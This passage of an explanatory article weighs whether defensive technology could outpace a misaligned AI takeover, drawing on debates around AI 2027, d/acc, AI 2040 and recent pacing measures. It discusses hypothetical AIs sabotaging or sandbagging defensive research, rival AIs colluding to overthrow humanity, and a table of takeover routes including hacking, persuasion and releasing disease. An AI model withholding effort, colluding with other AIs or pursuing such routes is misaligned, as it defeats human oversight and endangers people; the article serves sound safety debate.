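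So far the companies have stayed close together. In late November, Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That roughly meets Kokotajlo's condition for now. But he was talking about a period when AI improves AI, and a three-month lead could then mean a much larger difference in ability.

### Defenses designed by an AI nobody can trust

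Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. In *AI 2027* the new medicines and machines all come from AI, and the best AIs have formed a coalition against humanity. If a defense threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or supply a version that didn't work. Having more AI companies would not necessarily help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data, and those AIs might all end up with the same faults.

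Kokotajlo made a similar argument, and Davidson answered that the AI might reveal that it was holding back. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts found a good idea that the AI should have found, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson conceded that a company in a race probably wouldn't do this, and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

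Kokotajlo thinks an AI could fall short on defensive work without anyone being able to prove bad intent. He compares this to OpenAI, which he says could do more to prevent a few people from gaining unaccountable power over AI, though the public can't agree on whether its failure to do so is suspicious. An AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. The researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that a company has far more influence over its own AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses.

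Some defenses are much easier to check than others. An engineer can test a filter by counting the particles that get through, and a lamp without a network connection has no software to hack. It is far harder to tell whether an AI-designed immune treatment has a hidden weakness, or whether a sensor will report every dangerous sequence except one. If people trusted only the filters and lamps, they could cut transmission by at most Buterin's factor of 4. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would still infect nearly four. Simple equipment therefore partly answers Demski's objection, but it would not be enough to stop the most contagious diseases.

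### Rival AIs that cooperate

Buterin's argument supports having several strong AIs, because one could defend people against another. Finnveden fears that if all of them were misaligned, they would work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. The American and Chinese AIs do this in *AI 2027*. Finnveden sees some merit in having several companies supply AI to the military, but thinks it would become extremely hard to stop the systems from cooperating as they grew more capable.

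Another reader suggested that an AI might do better by siding with people. Three AIs that divided everything equally would get a third each, while humanity might offer one of them 80 percent for help against the other two. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence or check that it was genuine, so the AI would break the bargain once it no longer needed them.

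Davidson thinks people have some advantages in such negotiations. A single AI could expose the others, and people could make their promises credible through courts and contracts. AIs planning a coup would have to trust partners who were already breaking the law and lying, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. An AI with modest wants might also settle for much less than 80 percent.

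Finnveden accepts that such offers are worth making. But even if generous offers could prevent a takeover, he puts the chance that people would make them below 50 percent. People might also be unable to tell which AI was being truthful about the others. Davidson grants that superintelligent AIs would eventually get good at making useful deals, while humans might not.

The exchange is speculation about minds that don't exist yet, so it can't settle whether rivals would cooperate. It does show that a second AI helps only if people can tell whether it is on their side. Buterin's personal assistants have the same problem. Kokotajlo points out that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and that American leaders probably wouldn't trust a Chinese assistant and would be right not to.

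### What the attacker has to build

Slow construction hurts defenders less if the attacker also has to build things before attacking. How much the attacker has to build depends on the kind of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Does it share the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking the defenses | computers it already uses | hardly |
| Persuading people not to defend themselves | access to officials and the public | hardly |
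| Releasing a disease | a laboratory and a way to spread the germs | for weeks or months |
| Killing people with drones | factories, materials and launch sites | yes |
| Defeating an army | a large force of robots and weapons | yes |
| Surviving without people | robots that run power stations, mines and chip factories | yes, probably for years |

The biological attack gives the attacker the greatest advantage, because germs multiply by themselves. The attacker might need only one laboratory, while the defenders have to install filters in hundreds of millions of rooms. But an AI that killed nearly everyone too early would lose the workers who keep its computers running. Consensus-1 attacks only after robots have built an economy that no longer depends on people.

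An AI that needs such an economy would face much of the same delay as the defenders, which supports Davidson's view. The defenders could use those years to install filters, and might use some of the same factories. But the AI doesn't have to hide what it builds or pay for it alone. In *AI 2027*, governments and investors finance the robots because they expect profits and military strength. Filters would have to compete with those projects for money, materials and workers.

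Some dangerous AIs would not have to wait. One that wanted power rather than human extinction could keep people working for it, and one that didn't care about its own survival could attack as soon as it had a weapon. A takeover by hacking and persuasion might also come first, giving the AI control of the factories and of the organizations installing the defenders' filters.

Kokotajlo adds that defenses against disease and hacking might prevent a sudden defeat but not a slower one. Even if France protected its people and networks perfectly, it would face an army of robots made in the world's two largest economies. Buterin would presumably reply that a serious chance of failure is enough to deter an attack. That is plausible if the attack depends on surprise, but less so if the AI can keep building until it is certain to win.

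### Whether anyone would build the defenses first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, doubts that people would prepare even if they could. He hadn't read Buterin's essay and was responding to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. If it does, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why did nobody build it before the problem appeared? He added that even after COVID-19, governments hadn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in fast defenses.

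The history of vaccines and power transformers mostly supports him. The US government cancelled mRNA projects only a few years after a pandemic, and utilities have little reason to buy spare transformers for an attack that may never come. Browser makers did switch to post-quantum key exchange before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old methods, but they could send the change to users in a routine update. Someone would have to approve, pay for and install Buterin's lamps and filters in every building.

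AI companies have begun to take an interest in biodefense. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a long-term agenda for using AI against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Partners in the life sciences would gather evidence on what helps.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, with a page on what people could start building immediately, a page on where events would go differently, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs would fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who would build the loyal assistants, and when. He said nobody would be able to build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

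### Two scenarios with more time

The closest thing to an answer is a scenario from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology. Its *AI Pathways* describes two futures, one built around AI tools with limited independence and the other around d/acc. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts, including Buterin for the d/acc version. In the d/acc future, progress comes from local cooperation, technology that protects privacy, and systems designed to withstand shocks.

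According to the Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, both scenarios run to 2035, which gives defenders five more years than they have in *AI 2027*. The institute aimed to show what d/acc might look like in practice, and presents the work as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction. It also had the forecasting site Metaculus ask questions about important milestones. These questions stay open until 2030, so people will be able to compare at least part of this future with what happens.

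Kokotajlo's own team takes a different approach in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which recommends creating the extra time by agreement. In this plan, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo explained its four principles to Rodriguez and Cox:

- Buy time by preventing AI from improving itself at runaway speed.
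- Make AI research transparent, so that outsiders can see how companies train their models.
- Spread AI widely, and let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep the progress reversible, for example by destroying new data centers if the agreement collapses, so that a renewed race would not be even faster.

The third principle would help meet Buterin's requirement for a strong second AI, and transparency would make it easier to judge whether that AI was trustworthy. The slowdown would also leave plenty of time to build defenses. In the plan, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s, and countries limit themselves to one doubling a year. In the mid-2030s they pause AI at the level of top human experts, and they can extend the pause until someone knows how to make a superintelligence safe. An economy that doubled every year could treat the air in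 most buildings within a few years, if governments chose to pay for it.

Kokotajlo's team thinks each country could check that the other was keeping its promise. About 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare to each other. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new center. But the team puts the chance of such an agreement at only 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if one is reached.

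In an exchange hosted by the AI Futures Project, one reader objected that watching data centers won't help if researchers publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other, as governments do with nuclear secrets. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Others pointed out that the plan tries to slow research into better methods, and that most past improvements needed a lot of computing power. If a small laboratory could do without that power, inspectors would have far more places to watch.

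### Days, months and years of delay

Companies have also begun to slow themselves down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down while its rivals kept going.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was doing so to a limited extent. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gives two main reasons for the delay, better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, and says that no incident prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial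 in such a close race. A reader wondered whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural break between two stages of training. Outsiders can't easily check this.

The delay has much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days in dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed one training run, while its staff and existing models can keep looking for improvements.

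Amodei's proposed waiting period would do more. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are longer than a single wait because they add up over several generations of models, but they are still modest because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait.

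Suppose, for example, that installers can equip 10 percent of a country's rooms with air treatment each year.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Rooms treated in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | less than 0.1% |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 1% |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 3.5% |
| The plan in *AI 2040* | 10 years | 100% |

The delays don't all refer to the same level of AI, and the estimates come from a model with many uncertain assumptions. Even so, the first three delays would have to be many times longer to matter much for work on buildings. They could matter more for software. In 126 days, maintainers could release a patch and about half of its users could install it, if the release took as long as the average for Project Glasswing's reports and installation took as long as the average in Moody's data.

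Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would deprive people of the technology's benefits. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

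Buterin agrees that superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He favors a treaty on the most advanced computer chips, partly because the technology for checking compliance would also help protect computers from attack. His main worry is that armed forces would demand an exemption. If they got one, military AI would keep improving while civilian companies slowed down, and the people installing filters would have less time than the treaty was meant to give them.
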